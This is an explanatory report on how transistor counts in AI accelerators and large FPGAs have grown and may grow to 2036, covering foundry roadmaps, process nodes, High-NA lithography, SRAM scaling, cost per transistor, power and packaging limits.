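The VP1802 and NVIDIA's A100 make a good comparison because TSMC manufactured both on 7 nm processes and their makers presented both in 2020. The VP1802 has 70% more transistors. Its peak speeds come from Voogel and colleagues, and the A100's come from NVIDIA's ratings.

| | VP1802 | A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors (billion) | 92 | 54.2 |
| Peak 8-bit operations per second (trillion) | 99 from hard blocks, 107 from programmable logic | 624 |
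| Peak 32-bit FLOP/s (trillion) | 23 | 19.5 |
| 8-bit operations per second per transistor | 1,100 to 2,200 | 11,500 |
| 32-bit FLOP/s per transistor | 250 | 360 |

The A100 does about eleven times as much 8-bit arithmetic per transistor as the FPGA's hard blocks. Even if the FPGA could also use every lookup table for multiplication, the ratio would be about five. This lead comes from the A100's dedicated matrix units. In 32-bit arithmetic, excluding those units, the A100 does only about 1.4 times as much per transistor.

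Hard blocks make a similar difference within the FPGA. The VP1802 gets 99 trillion operations per second from 14,400 multiplier blocks and 107 trillion from 3.4 million lookup tables, so one block performs as many operations per second as about 220 tables. Voogel and colleagues also report that peak 8-bit speed rose 2.6 times from the previous-generation VU13P. Peak 32-bit floating-point speed rose about 33 times because the new multiplier blocks handle floating-point numbers directly. AMD later added blocks for AI. TechInsights' *Versal Adds AI To Premium Line* describes the VP2802 as nearly identical to the VP1802 except for AI engines that reach 157 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

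Peak speeds are an imperfect guide to how the chips would compare on a real AI model. An engineer can shape an FPGA's circuits around one model and keep more of its multipliers in use. The VP1802 can also read its on-chip memory at 123 terabytes per second, although that memory holds only 124 megabytes, far too little for a large language model. But long routes through the programmable wiring can keep a design below the clock speed that the peak figure assumes. Only tests of both chips on the same models would show how much of the A100's lead remains in practice.

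### What the largest FPGAs are for

The design of AMD's VP1902 suggests that arithmetic is not the main reason to buy a large FPGA. The chip has 2.5 times as many logic cells as the VP1802 but fewer than half as many multiplier blocks (6,864). According to EEJournal, it has no AI engines, and its three main markets are large systems for emulating new chips, desktop prototyping and test equipment.

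Engineers want to find costly errors in a chip design before paying to manufacture it. They first simulate the design in software, which is slow. They then load it into an emulator, such as a system of many FPGAs configured to reproduce the future chip's circuits. In a case study with Siemens, AMD says that once the design has stopped changing daily, customers move it to an FPGA prototype, which is faster still, and run firmware and an operating system on it. This lets the software team start work before the chip exists.

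Large FPGAs are more valuable for this purpose because FPGAs have such low density that a new processor rarely fits on one, and signals travel much more slowly between packages than within one. Bauer of AMD told All About Circuits that a design of half a billion or a billion gates might be spread over many devices, and that emulated designs run more slowly than the final silicon. In Gaitonde's example, a design needs four VU19Ps but only two of the newer VP1902s. Using the newer chips cuts the slowest signal path's crossings between packages from three to one and its crossings between dies from twelve to four.

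Engineers also need to debug the design, which they do by setting breakpoints, stopping the emulated chip and reading its registers. Gaitonde reports that, by AMD's own analysis, this is eight times faster on the VP1902 than on the VU19P.

According to Gaitonde, the maximum capacity of emulation systems grew from 5 million gates in 2006 to 60 billion in 2023, a 12,000-fold increase. The capacity of the largest single FPGA grew only 56-fold over the same period, so most of the increase must have come from connecting more chips. At four transistors per gate, 60 billion gates are equivalent to 240 billion transistors, slightly more than NVIDIA's Blackwell has.

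## What do industry roadmaps project for the next ten years?

If the growth of the past decade continues, the largest AI accelerator will have 1 trillion transistors around 2030 and about 7 trillion in 2036. Reaching a trillion by 2030 looks achievable based on chipmakers' published plans. Chipmakers would do this mainly by fitting more silicon into each package, because the next manufacturing processes add little density.

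### Who publishes roadmaps, and what they commit to

Research roadmaps look furthest ahead, but they describe what engineers think is possible and don't commit any company to making it. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), published by the engineering society IEEE, lists the dimensions and structures that chips would need to keep improving for about fifteen years. It succeeded the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), whose last edition covered 2015. imec, a Belgian research institute where competing chipmakers share early development work, publishes its own list of process generations into the 2030s.

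Foundries, or contract chipmakers such as TSMC, make firmer commitments. Their customers start designing chips years before production, using the foundry's design rules for a particular process, so a late process delays their products too. TSMC, Samsung and Intel usually give each process a production year and often a density gain, but only for about three years ahead. Even these plans can be dropped. Intel warned investors in July 2025 that it might pause or cancel its 14A process if no large outside customer committed to it.

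Product plans cover the next year or two and seldom mention transistors. The Korea Times' *Amazon unveils new open-weight AI model, faster chip at annual conference* reports that Amazon's Trainium4 will arrive in the second half of 2027 with ten times the computing power of Trainium3. Tesla expects its sixth-generation chip to have 80 times the computing performance of its fourth, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding*. Neither company gave a transistor count, which can't be worked out from computing performance alone.

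### Extending the record to 2036

One trillion transistors is three times Rubin's 336 billion, or 1.57 doublings. At the ten-year rate of one doubling every 2.2 years, that increase would take about three and a half years. Rubin's first shipments are in the second half of 2026, so leading chips would reach one trillion transistors in 2030. If the count again grew 22-fold in ten years, it would rise from Rubin's 336 billion to 7.4 trillion in 2036.

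If NVIDIA stays with two dies, the package's transistor count would grow at the slower single-die rate, doubling every 2.9 years. It would reach a trillion in about 2031 and 3.7 trillion in 2036. These estimates are slightly high because that rate includes growth in die area, and NVIDIA's dies have no room left to grow. If only density increases, doubling every 3.3 years, two dies would have 2.8 trillion transistors in 2036.

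### The trillion-transistor forecasts

In March 2024, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, and its chief scientist, Philip Wong, forecast in *How We'll Reach a 1 Trillion Transistor GPU* that "within a decade a multichiplet GPU will have more than 1 trillion transistors". (A chiplet is one of several dies that together make up a processor.) They said a trillion was ten times as many transistors as a typical GPU had at the time.

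Growing tenfold in ten years means doubling every 3.0 years, which is slower than NVIDIA's 22-fold growth in the decade to 2026. The forecast also started from a low base, since AMD's MI300X already had 153 billion transistors and NVIDIA announced Blackwell, with 208 billion, in the same month as the article. From Blackwell, reaching a trillion by March 2034 would require doubling only every 4.4 years. Liu and Wong wrote "more than" a trillion, so their forecast is best read as a minimum.

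TSMC had set a more ambitious target at an engineering conference in December 2023. TechPowerUp's *TSMC Plans to Put a Trillion Transistors on a Single Package* reports that the company aims for more than one trillion transistors per package by 2030, and eventually 200 billion on a single die. Intel had set the same package target for 2030 in 2022. TSMC's target implies a doubling every 2.6 years, measured from the MI300X, which launched in December 2023.

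| Forecast or projection | One trillion per package | Count in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's ten-year rate per package | about 2030 | 7.4 trillion |
| NVIDIA's ten-year rate per die, with two dies | about 2031 | 3.7 trillion |
| TSMC (2023) and Intel (2022) targets | by 2030 | – |
| Liu and Wong (2024) | by 2034 | 1.6 trillion, if growth continued at the same rate |

The two parts of TSMC's target are consistent, since five dies of 200 billion transistors each make a trillion. Rubin's dies have up to 168 billion each, so the die target is about 19% higher. To reach the package target, the count per package must triple in four years, which means doubling every 2.5 years. All of these forecasts exclude memory stacks. Rubin already has about 2.8 trillion transistors when its memory is included.

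### Processes after 2 nm

Most published process plans now end in 2029. Chipmakers' nominal process sizes are no longer whole nanometres, so TSMC names its next processes in ångströms, or tenths of a nanometre. A16 is nominally a 1.6 nm process and A14 a 1.4 nm one.

| Process | Planned production | Stated density gain |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N2 | since late 2025 | about 15% over 3 nm |
| TSMC A16 | second half of 2026 | 7–10% over N2P, a refined N2 |
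| TSMC N2U | 2028 | 2–3% over N2P |
| TSMC A14 | 2028 | 20–25% over 2 nm |
| TSMC A13 | 2029 | same circuit in 6% less area than A14 |
| TSMC A12 | 2029 | none given |
| Samsung SF2Z | 2027 | none given |
| Intel 14A | trial production in 2027, as planned in 2025 | about 30% over 18A |

TSMC's projected density gain for A14 has varied. TSMC (2025) promised an increase in logic density of more than 20%. *Mass production of A14 process slated for 2028* (Chang, Chung and Huang, 2026) quotes the company's chairman, C.C. Wei, as saying "almost 20 percent" in July 2026. He repeated that figure in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). Slides shown to chip designers gave higher figures. Hardwareluxx's *TSMC nennt Details zu A14-Fertigung im Vergleich zu N2P* lists an overall gain of 25%, and 22% or 23% in a separate comparison. These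 numbers probably describe different mixes of circuits. The production date of 2028 did not change.

According to Hardwareluxx, A14 will increase the density of on-chip memory (SRAM) by 28%, after gains of 6% from 5 nm to 3 nm and 11% from 3 nm to 2 nm. That brings it to about 48 million bits per square millimetre. At six transistors per bit, an 800-square-millimetre die filled with only SRAM would have about 230 billion transistors, compared with TSMC's target of 200 billion per die.

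TSMC (2026) describes A13 as a direct shrink of A14 that saves 6% of the area, so the same silicon holds only 6.4% more transistors. Together, A14 and A13 raise density by 28% to 33% over N2 in about four years. At that pace, density would double about once a decade, compared with every 3.3 years for NVIDIA's chips since 2016.

NVIDIA may do better than this, because density also depends on chip design: Blackwell's density rose about 30% within one process generation. NVIDIA has also been using processes a few years old, so it could get a one-time gain by moving to the newest. TSMC may announce a larger step for the early 2030s. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会：Q4营收指引超预期6%*, reports that TSMC will start using High-NA EUV, a lithography system that prints finer detail, in 2030. But nothing in the plans to 2029 would keep density growing at its recent rate.

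### Moving power to the back of the wafer

In a conventional chip, the wires that carry power and the wires that carry signals share the layers above the transistors. Backside power delivery moves the power wires beneath the transistors. The manufacturer builds the transistors and signal wiring, turns the wafer over, thins it, and connects the power supply from behind. This leaves more room for signal wires, and power reaches the transistors through shorter, thicker wires that lose less voltage. Designers can pack circuits somewhat more tightly, but the technique does not shrink the transistors. TSMC states a density gain of at most 10% for A16, its first process with backside power.

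The three leading manufacturers are introducing backside power at different times. 周 (2026), in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*, reports that Samsung plans to introduce it in 2027 and that Intel had planned to do so with its 20A process, which it then cancelled. Intel brought it to market with 18A instead. TSMC's A16 is due to be ready in the second half of 2026, but volumes will depend on when customers launch chips that use it. At TSMC's October investor conference, analysts asked whether electricity shortages would push more customers to backside power. Wei said they would not, adding that some AI accelerators may need it but phone chips do not.

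### Stacking transistors and stacking dies

With N2, TSMC switched to transistors whose gate wraps all the way around thin horizontal sheets of silicon. This controls the current better at small sizes, but each transistor still needs its own area on the wafer. Digital circuits use transistors in complementary pairs, one that conducts when its gate voltage is high and one that conducts when it is low, and today the two sit side by side. A complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) stacks them, so the pair takes up little more area than a single transistor. This saves less than half the area because wires still have to reach the lower transistor.

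TSMC, Intel and Samsung had all shown laboratory versions of the CFET by the end of 2023, but none of the processes in the table uses it. Imec's 2022 research roadmap projects CFET production from around 2032, starting with a generation called A5, and runs to A2 in 2036.

The IRDS roadmap relies even more on stacking. In its 2022 edition, the spacing of transistors and wires almost stops shrinking after 2028. Most later gains come from building extra layers of transistors on the same wafer, with two layers around 2031 and four around 2034. At the projected spacing, a single layer in 2034 would hold just under twice as many transistors as a layer at the 3 nm node, and four layers would bring the total gain to between seven and eight times. The transistor density of NVIDIA's chips grew 8.4 times in the past decade. A similar gain by the mid-2030s is therefore possible in principle, but it depends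 on a kind of transistor layering that no company yet manufactures for processors.

Manufacturers can already stack finished dies by bonding one on top of another with dense copper connections. AMD's accelerators have used this method since the MI300X. TSMC plans to offer stacks of two A14 dies in 2029, with 1.8 times as many connections per unit area as its 2 nm stacks. Liu and Wong see no reason why the density of such connections could not grow tenfold or more.

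Stacking two dies can double the transistor count without making the package wider. But unlike the CFET, it uses twice as much processed silicon, so the number of transistors per square millimetre of silicon stays the same.

### Packages measured in reticles

TSMC mounts the dies and memory stacks of most leading accelerators on a shared layer of wiring, using a method it calls CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). TSMC measures the layer's area in reticles, each 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, as Hardwareluxx's *Quad-Die-Package* explains. The memory stacks take up part of the layer, so a 5.5-reticle package has room for far fewer than five full-size processor dies.

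| Package size | Area (mm²) | Planned production | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 reticles | about 4,700 | in production | – |
| 9.5 reticles | about 8,200 | 2027 (plan of April 2025) | 12 or more memory stacks |
| 14 reticles | about 12,000 | 2028 | about 10 large processor dies, 20 memory stacks |
| More than 14 reticles | over 12,000 | 2029 | 24 memory stacks |
| 40 reticles (SoW-X) | about 34,000 | 2029 | a system the size of a wafer |

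The sizes for 2028 and 2029 come from TSMC, and the 24 memory stacks from Focus Taiwan.

A package with room for ten large dies could hold more than a trillion transistors without any improvement in density. Ten dies like Rubin's would have about 1.7 trillion. Six would be enough for a trillion, or five if each die had 200 billion.

The projections for 2036 are much higher. If density only doubles in ten years, as TSMC's plans to 2029 suggest, a full-size die would have about 340 billion transistors. Reaching 3.7 trillion would then take 11 dies, slightly more than the 14-reticle package holds, and reaching 7.4 trillion would take 22. A wafer-sized system could hold that many, but whether it counts as one accelerator or a small cluster is a matter of definition, as with Cerebras's chips. If density instead kept doubling every 3.3 years, 7.4 trillion would need only five or six dies.

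Dates for the largest packages are less dependable than dates for new processes. In April 2025, TSMC scheduled its wafer-sized SoW-X for 2027, but a year later it expected the product in 2029. The A14 process, meanwhile, stayed on schedule for 2028. In October 2026, TSMC was still developing its 9-reticle and 14-reticle packages, according to 张. It is also working on an alternative to CoWoS that should cost less. In July, Chang and colleagues reported that this alternative was about a year from production.

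### What NVIDIA and AMD plan to sell

In March 2025, NVIDIA announced Rubin Ultra, an accelerator that was supposed to combine four reticle-sized dies in one package and arrive in the second half of 2027. Four Rubin dies have up to 672 billion transistors, so the count per package would have doubled in about a year. Shilov reported in *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray, the world's first AI GPU* that NVIDIA still showed the four-die design in March 2026.

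NVIDIA now appears to have abandoned that design. Hardwareluxx's *Probleme beim Packaging* (2026) relays a SemiAnalysis report that the company had dropped it. SemiAnalysis gave no reason, but the suspected cause is warping. A large package can bend by a few micrometres during manufacture, which is enough for some dies to lose contact with the wiring below. In *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra開発中止の真相*, the Japanese hardware columnist 大原 (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that two rounds of prototypes on a 9.5-reticle package did not work. He also notes that Rubin Ultra was missing from the product slide NVIDIA showed in June, and that the company seems to be moving the name to a different configuration.

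NVIDIA has not confirmed any of this. In July it said that its roadmap was intact, but *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) notes that Huang did not address a rumoured delay to Kyber, the rack designed for Rubin Ultra. Multiplayer.it's *NVIDIA smentisce le indiscrezioni sui ritardi di Rubin e Kyber* reports the company's response as a denial of delays to both Rubin and Kyber. Even without a delay, NVIDIA could still ship a chip called Rubin Ultra with two dies, which would keep its transistor count near 336 billion.

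Four-die GPUs may return in 2028. In November 2026 NVIDIA announced Rubin HPC, a chip for scientific computing with more than 50,000 CUDA cores (NVIDIA's name for the GPU's basic arithmetic units). Rubin has 28,672 cores across two dies, so three such dies would have 43,008 and four would have 57,344. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026) therefore infers that the chip has four dies, though NVIDIA has not described its layout. A four-die chip would have up to 672 billion transistors, slightly more than the roughly 620 billion that the ten-year trend gives for 2028.

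Feynman, the generation after Rubin, is also due in 2028. DonanımHaber's *Nvidia durmuyor* forecasts mass production in the second half of the year, on TSMC's A16 process with stacked dies and backside power, but reports that neither NVIDIA nor TSMC has confirmed these details. Stacking affects the transistor count more than the process does. By TSMC's stated gains, A16 is about a quarter denser than 3 nm, so two unstacked, full-size dies would have roughly 420 billion transistors, well short of the trend. A second layer of processor dies could put Feynman above the trend. If one layer holds mostly cache and wiring, as in AMD's designs, the count will depend on what NVIDIA puts in that layer.

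AMD has given even less information to forecast from. In January 2026 it announced the MI500 series for 2027, on a 2 nm process with a newer generation of HBM. It claimed up to 1,000 times the AI performance of the MI300X but gave no transistor count. The compute dies in the MI455X already use 2 nm, so any large increase in the MI500's count would probably require more silicon.

### How earlier roadmaps turned out

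The 2001 edition of the ITRS made projections through 2016, the year NVIDIA released the P100. It projected that a high-performance processor in 2016 would have about 8.8 billion transistors on 310 square millimetres, or 29 million per square millimetre. This meant the count would double every three years, the same rate Liu and Wong later chose.

Intel's largest mainstream server processor of early 2016 came close to the projected transistor count, with about 7.2 billion, 18% fewer than projected. But it measured 456 square millimetres, so its density was little more than half the projected figure. NVIDIA's P100, with its many copies of small arithmetic units, came closer to the projected density, at 25 million transistors per square millimetre. Its die measured 610 square millimetres, so its total of 15.3 billion transistors was well above the roadmap's projection.

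The 2001 roadmap predicted transistor counts well, but it overestimated the speed of a single processor core by a factor of seven. It projected clock rates of nearly 29 GHz by 2016, when the fastest desktop processors ran at a little over 4 GHz and the P100 at about 1.5 GHz. The forecast assumed that Dennard's rules would continue to hold, but they broke down within about five years of publication.

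Later roadmaps were right about the direction of change, but their dates were too early. The last ITRS edition projected that transistor gates would stop getting shorter after 2021 and that stacked layers of transistors would arrive in 2024. As of 2026, no manufacturer sells processors with stacked transistor layers. imec's 2022 roadmap put the 2 nm generation in 2024 and A14 in 2026. TSMC started 2 nm production in late 2025 and plans A14 for 2028. Generation names don't correspond exactly between organisations, but delays of one to two years in forecasts made no more than four years ahead are a reason to treat imec's 2032 date for the CFET as early.

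## What could slow the growth in transistor counts?

No known obstacle is likely to stop transistor counts from growing before the mid-2030s, but several could make the growth slower and more expensive. On-chip memory, for example, has already become difficult to shrink.

### Memory cells that stopped shrinking

An SRAM cell, the six-transistor circuit that stores one bit, takes up 0.021 square micrometres on both TSMC's 5 nm process and N3E, the main version of its 3 nm process. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported these sizes from a TSMC conference talk. An earlier version, N3B, had shrunk the cell by only 5%, to 0.0199 square micrometres. The article put the density gain for a chip's transistors in general at 1.6 to 1.7 times.

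SRAM is hard to shrink because designers already build it from the smallest transistors a process offers. Each cell relies on a balance between its transistors to hold its bit. As the transistors get smaller, random differences between neighbours disturb that balance more, so on a chip with billions of cells, some would lose their data.

Cache therefore takes a growing share of the silicon. WikiChip Fuse analyzed a hypothetical chip with 10 billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM. The SRAM fills about 18% of the chip at 16 nm, 22% at 5 nm and nearly 30% at 3 nm.

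Adding cache also no longer easily raises a chip's transistor density. At six transistors per bit, WikiChip Fuse's estimate for N3E comes to about 200 million transistors per square millimetre of SRAM. That is twice the average density of the H100, which uses cells from the 5 nm generation, but Rubin's average is already about 210 million.

TSMC's 2 nm process raised SRAM density somewhat without shrinking the memory cell. TSMC's *Memory* lists a density of 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, 1.1 times that of the previous generation, and a cell that still measures 0.021 square micrometres. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* gives a cell size of 0.0175 square micrometres, which TSMC's own figure contradicts.

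TSMC achieved the gain by putting 512 memory cells on each bitline instead of 256, according to *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* (LaPedus, 2025). A bitline is the wire that connects a column of cells to the read and write circuits, so putting more cells on each one means the chip needs fewer of these circuits for the same amount of memory. The number of cells is limited because every idle cell leaks a little current, and too much leakage obscures the signal from the cell being read. The 2 nm transistors raise that limit because they conduct more current when on, relative to what they leak when off. *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (IEEE Spectrum, 2025) reports that Intel's 18A process reached the same density with the same cell size.

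A trick like this is hard to repeat because longer bitlines are slower and harder to drive. TSMC nevertheless promises a further 28% from its A14 process. Chip designers can also move the cache to a separate die. LaPedus describes how AMD began bonding a cache die on top of some processors in 2022, and AMD's accelerators now keep much of their cache in a lower layer of silicon. This frees space for logic on the newest process but requires an extra die and a bonding step.

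### A printing field half the size

Chipmakers print the finest layers of a chip with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which reflects off a patterned mask and then off mirrors that shrink the pattern onto the wafer. The smallest feature they can print is proportional to the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture (NA), a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics accept. ASML, the Dutch company that makes EUV machines, raised the NA from 0.33 to 0.55 in its newest "High-NA" models, which in principle allows features to be 40% smaller.

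With the wider cone, the incoming and reflected light would start to overlap at the mask. ASML solved this by shrinking the pattern eightfold in one direction and fourfold in the other, instead of fourfold in both. Jain, Gupta and Wöltgens explain in *Design Enablement of Low-Cost Stitching in High-NA EUV Patterning* that the mask stayed the same size. One exposure therefore covers 26 by 16.5 millimetres instead of 26 by 33, and the largest die it can print falls from 858 to 429 square millimetres, a little over half the area of each of Rubin's main dies.

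A designer can still make a large die by stitching two exposures together. One way is to keep fine wiring out of a narrow strip between the two halves and connect the halves with coarser wires in higher layers, which ordinary machines print in one exposure. Jain and colleagues tried this on the layouts of two small processors, with a strip one micrometre wide. Maximum clock speed fell by 2–3% and power rose by 1–3%. The effect on a GPU could be quite different, because both designs were at most about half a millimetre across and used an old 40 nm process. The strip would take up a negligible share of a large die, but it could cut through many of the repeated blocks, which designers would then have to move or redesign.

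Intel and ASML say that stitching carries no penalty, after aligning High-NA layers with ordinary ones to within 0.6 nanometres. But SemiAnalysis says it is unclear whether chip design companies will accept stitched dies, and TechInsights reports that AI chip designers had "revolted" against the half-size field.

The longer-term solution is a larger mask. ASML and TSMC announced in September that ASML aims to have a pilot line for 12-inch masks by 2031 and production-ready machines by 2033 (ASML, 2026). Braun reports in *Larger Masks Are Expected to Pave the Way for High-NA EUV* that the larger masks would again allow dies of about 800 square millimetres without stitching, and could raise the machines' productivity by about 40%.

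TSMC plans to use High-NA in volume from 2030, so NVIDIA may have to stitch its dies, make them smaller or avoid High-NA layers for three years or more. Waiting to adopt High-NA is a realistic choice. According to *Why is TSMC not in a rush to adopt high-NA EUV?* (van Gerven, 2026), TSMC's A13 and A12 processes, both due in 2029, will use ordinary EUV. However, Intel already prints some layers of its Panther Lake laptop processors with High-NA, according to ASML (2026).

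The choice is partly about money. TweakTown's *TSMC could skip High-NA EUV for its next-gen A14 process* gives a price of $380 million per machine and cites IBM researchers who say one High-NA exposure costs up to 2.5 times as much as an ordinary one. Braun says some customers can replace three ordinary masks with one. At 2.5 times the cost per exposure, High-NA would save about a sixth where it replaces three exposures but cost a quarter more where it replaces two.

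A smaller field would restrict the die more than the package. A package with room for ten full-size dies has room for about twenty half-size ones, with a similar number of transistors. However, more of the data would have to cross between dies, and those connections use energy and silicon.

### Has cost per transistor stopped falling?

For decades, each new process doubled density and lowered the cost of a transistor by 20–30% a year, according to TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*. Or-Bach, the head of a company that develops 3D chips, argued in 2014 that the cost had stopped falling at the 28 nm process. He had an interest in the claim because 3D chips are an alternative to shrinking transistors, but Milind Shah of Google also said at an engineering conference in 2023 that the cost had stayed flat in every generation since 28 nm. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper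 to make* reports that, in his analysis, the cost of 100 million gates had even risen since 2012.

In *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago*, PC Gamer asked how Google's claim could be right. Wafer prices allow a rough check. TSMC does not publish them, but commonly quoted estimates range from about $3,000 for a 28 nm wafer to about $30,000 for a 2 nm one. A 300 mm wafer has 70,700 square millimetres of silicon, so dividing its price by that area and by a chip's transistor density gives the silicon cost per transistor.

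| Chip | Process | Estimated wafer price | Density (million per mm²) | Silicon cost per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA M40 (2015) | 28 nm | $3,000 | 13 | $3.25 |
| NVIDIA P100 (2016) | 16 nm | $4,000 | 25 | $2.25 |
| NVIDIA A100 (2020) | 7 nm | $9,300 | 66 | $2.00 |
| NVIDIA H100 (2022) | 4N | $17,000 | 98 | $2.45 |
| NVIDIA Rubin (2026) | 3 nm | $20,000 | 210 | $1.35 |
| Rubin's design, if 15% denser | 2 nm | $30,000 | 240 | $1.75 |

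Shah's flat line fits the years from 2016 to 2022 well, but over the full period the cost fell by a factor of 2.4. That is about 8% a year, far slower than the historical rate. Shah's result may differ partly because he priced a fixed number of gates, while NVIDIA's density also reflects changes in design.

These numbers are approximate. Old processes were more expensive when they were new, so the true decline was probably larger. But the table does not include defects, which ruin more dies on a new process, or the cost of designing a chip, which has risen steeply.

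Both sides could agree that the cost per transistor will rise at the next nodes. If a 2 nm wafer costs 50% more than a 3 nm wafer and holds 15% more transistors, each transistor costs 30% more. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, a study by the analyst firm Creative Strategies, also finds that cost per transistor rises at N2 and A16, after staying nearly flat through N3E.

Makers of AI accelerators can absorb the increase. A wafer holds about 60 dies the size of the H100's, so at $17,000 a wafer each die costs around $280 before losses to defects. The H100 sold for about $30,000 in August 2023. Doubling the cost of the die would have added about 1% to that price. Makers of cheap chips have much less reason to move to a new process, so fewer products cover the cost of developing it.

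### Heat

A chip's power is roughly its transistor count times the average power each transistor draws. When the count doubles but power per transistor falls by less than half, the package runs hotter. NVIDIA's GPUs have followed this pattern for ten years. The power figures below include the memory in the package. They are NVIDIA's ratings, except for Rubin's, which come from press reports.

| Accelerator | Power (watts) | Watts per billion transistors |
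|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 300 | 20 |
| A100 (2020) | 400 | 7.4 |
| H100 (2022) | 700 | 8.8 |
| Blackwell (2024) | 1,000–1,200 | 4.8–5.8 |
| Rubin (2026) | 1,800–2,300 | 5.4–6.8 |

From the P100 to Rubin, power per transistor fell by a factor of about three to four while the transistor count rose 22-fold, so total power rose six- to eightfold. If both trends continued, the largest accelerator of 2036 would draw 11 to 18 kilowatts.

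Wires are a major reason that energy use falls so slowly. Every time a signal changes, the circuit has to charge or discharge a wire, which takes an amount of energy that depends on the wire's capacitance. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, note that capacitance per centimetre of wire has hardly changed in more than a decade, while chips now contain kilometres of it. (CMOS is the standard technology for digital chips.) They estimate that the arithmetic for one 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule). Sending a single bit across the chip takes 600 femtojoules, and reading a bit from DRAM takes about 5,000. Fetching one 16-bit number from DRAM therefore takes more than 500 times as much energy as calculating with it.

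Data-centre operators have adopted liquid cooling to remove heat, and chip designers have reduced power use with shorter number formats and with caches that keep data close to the arithmetic circuits. However, a site's electricity supply can support fewer chip packages when each one draws more power.

### How efficient can a chip become?

Physics sets a minimum for the energy of computing with ordinary logic gates. A NAND gate turns two input bits into one output bit, and in general the inputs can't be recovered from the output. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that losing information in this way must release heat. For each bit erased, the minimum is

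E = k_B × T × ln 2

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Switching a present-day CMOS gate takes at least 10⁻¹⁶ joules by Ho and colleagues' figures, about 35,000 times as much.

Practical chips can't get close to Landauer's limit, because a switch with so little energy would flip at random from thermal noise. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated how efficient ordinary CMOS could become while still working reliably. They split the energy of one 4-bit operation into two parts:

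energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

The estimate uses a range for each quantity. A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch in any cycle, so the low estimate is 30 switches. The high estimate of 3,000 allows for the control circuits that a real chip needs. Energy per switch ranges from 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and voltage from 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today. The wire for each switch is between 12.5 and 190 nanometres long.

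Drawing many random combinations from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Ho and colleagues assumed that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit multiplication takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. On that basis, the limit is about 207 times the efficiency of the H100. One standard deviation either way is a factor of five, which gives a range of about 40 to 1,000 times.

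Chips have used up little of that room for improvement since then. Rubin performs 4 petaFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and draws 1,800 to 2,300 watts, so it does 1.7 to 2.2 trillion operations per joule, compared with 1.4 trillion for the H100. On the central estimate, efficiency could still improve by a factor of about 130 to 170. GPU efficiency had been doubling about every 2.7 years, and at that pace the full 207-fold improvement would take until the early 2040s.

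The estimate doesn't cover chips that work in a fundamentally different way. Reversible circuits, for example, would recover most of the energy stored in each switch instead of turning it into heat. They require a complete redesign, and no company sells a processor built on them.

### Packaging and memory supply

A shortage of packaging or HBM reduces how many accelerators a company can make, and only indirectly reduces how many transistors each one has. The two are linked because a larger package takes more packaging capacity. By area, a 300 mm wafer has room for at most 15 of the 5.5-reticle packages that TSMC makes today, and at most five of the 14-reticle packages it plans for 2028. TSMC would need at least 2.5 times its packaging capacity to make the same number of accelerators in the larger packages.

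The larger packages may also not work, since NVIDIA's four-die Rubin Ultra reportedly failed. TSMC is responding mainly by expanding capacity and developing a cheaper alternative to its CoWoS packaging method.

HBM comes from only three large suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. SK Hynix and Micron had sold their 2026 output before the year began. Raising output is slow because a new memory factory takes years to build. A gigabyte of HBM also uses about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, so making more HBM leaves less memory for phones and PCs unless total production grows.

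Finer printing would fit more memory on each wafer. High-NA's half-size field matters little for memory because the dies are small. According to a September 2026 report on Euronext, SK Hynix is targeting 2028 for High-NA in DRAM mass production, and Samsung plans to introduce it by then. Neither plan relieves the 2026 shortage, which is due to a lack of factories, but suppliers can build more.

### A forecast that GPU progress would end

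In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu tried to predict when limits on transistor size would stop GPUs from getting faster. Their model, published as Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, used data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. They found that two features explained 95% of the variation in speed:

log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size in nanometres)

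The speed is for 32-bit arithmetic without the matrix units, and the cores are what NVIDIA calls CUDA cores.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu extended the trends in process size and core count until each met a limit. Process size could not fall below 0.7 nm, close to the width of a silicon atom, and would probably stop shrinking between 3 nm and 0.7 nm. After that, designers could add cores only by giving each core fewer transistors. The lowest ratio in the data was 600,000 transistors per core, and GPUs used for large AI experiments had at least 2.4 million.

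The model's median estimate was that the fastest GPUs would reach the limit on transistor size in 2030 and the limit on cores in 2033. It projected that their progress would end between 2027 and 2035, at a speed of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

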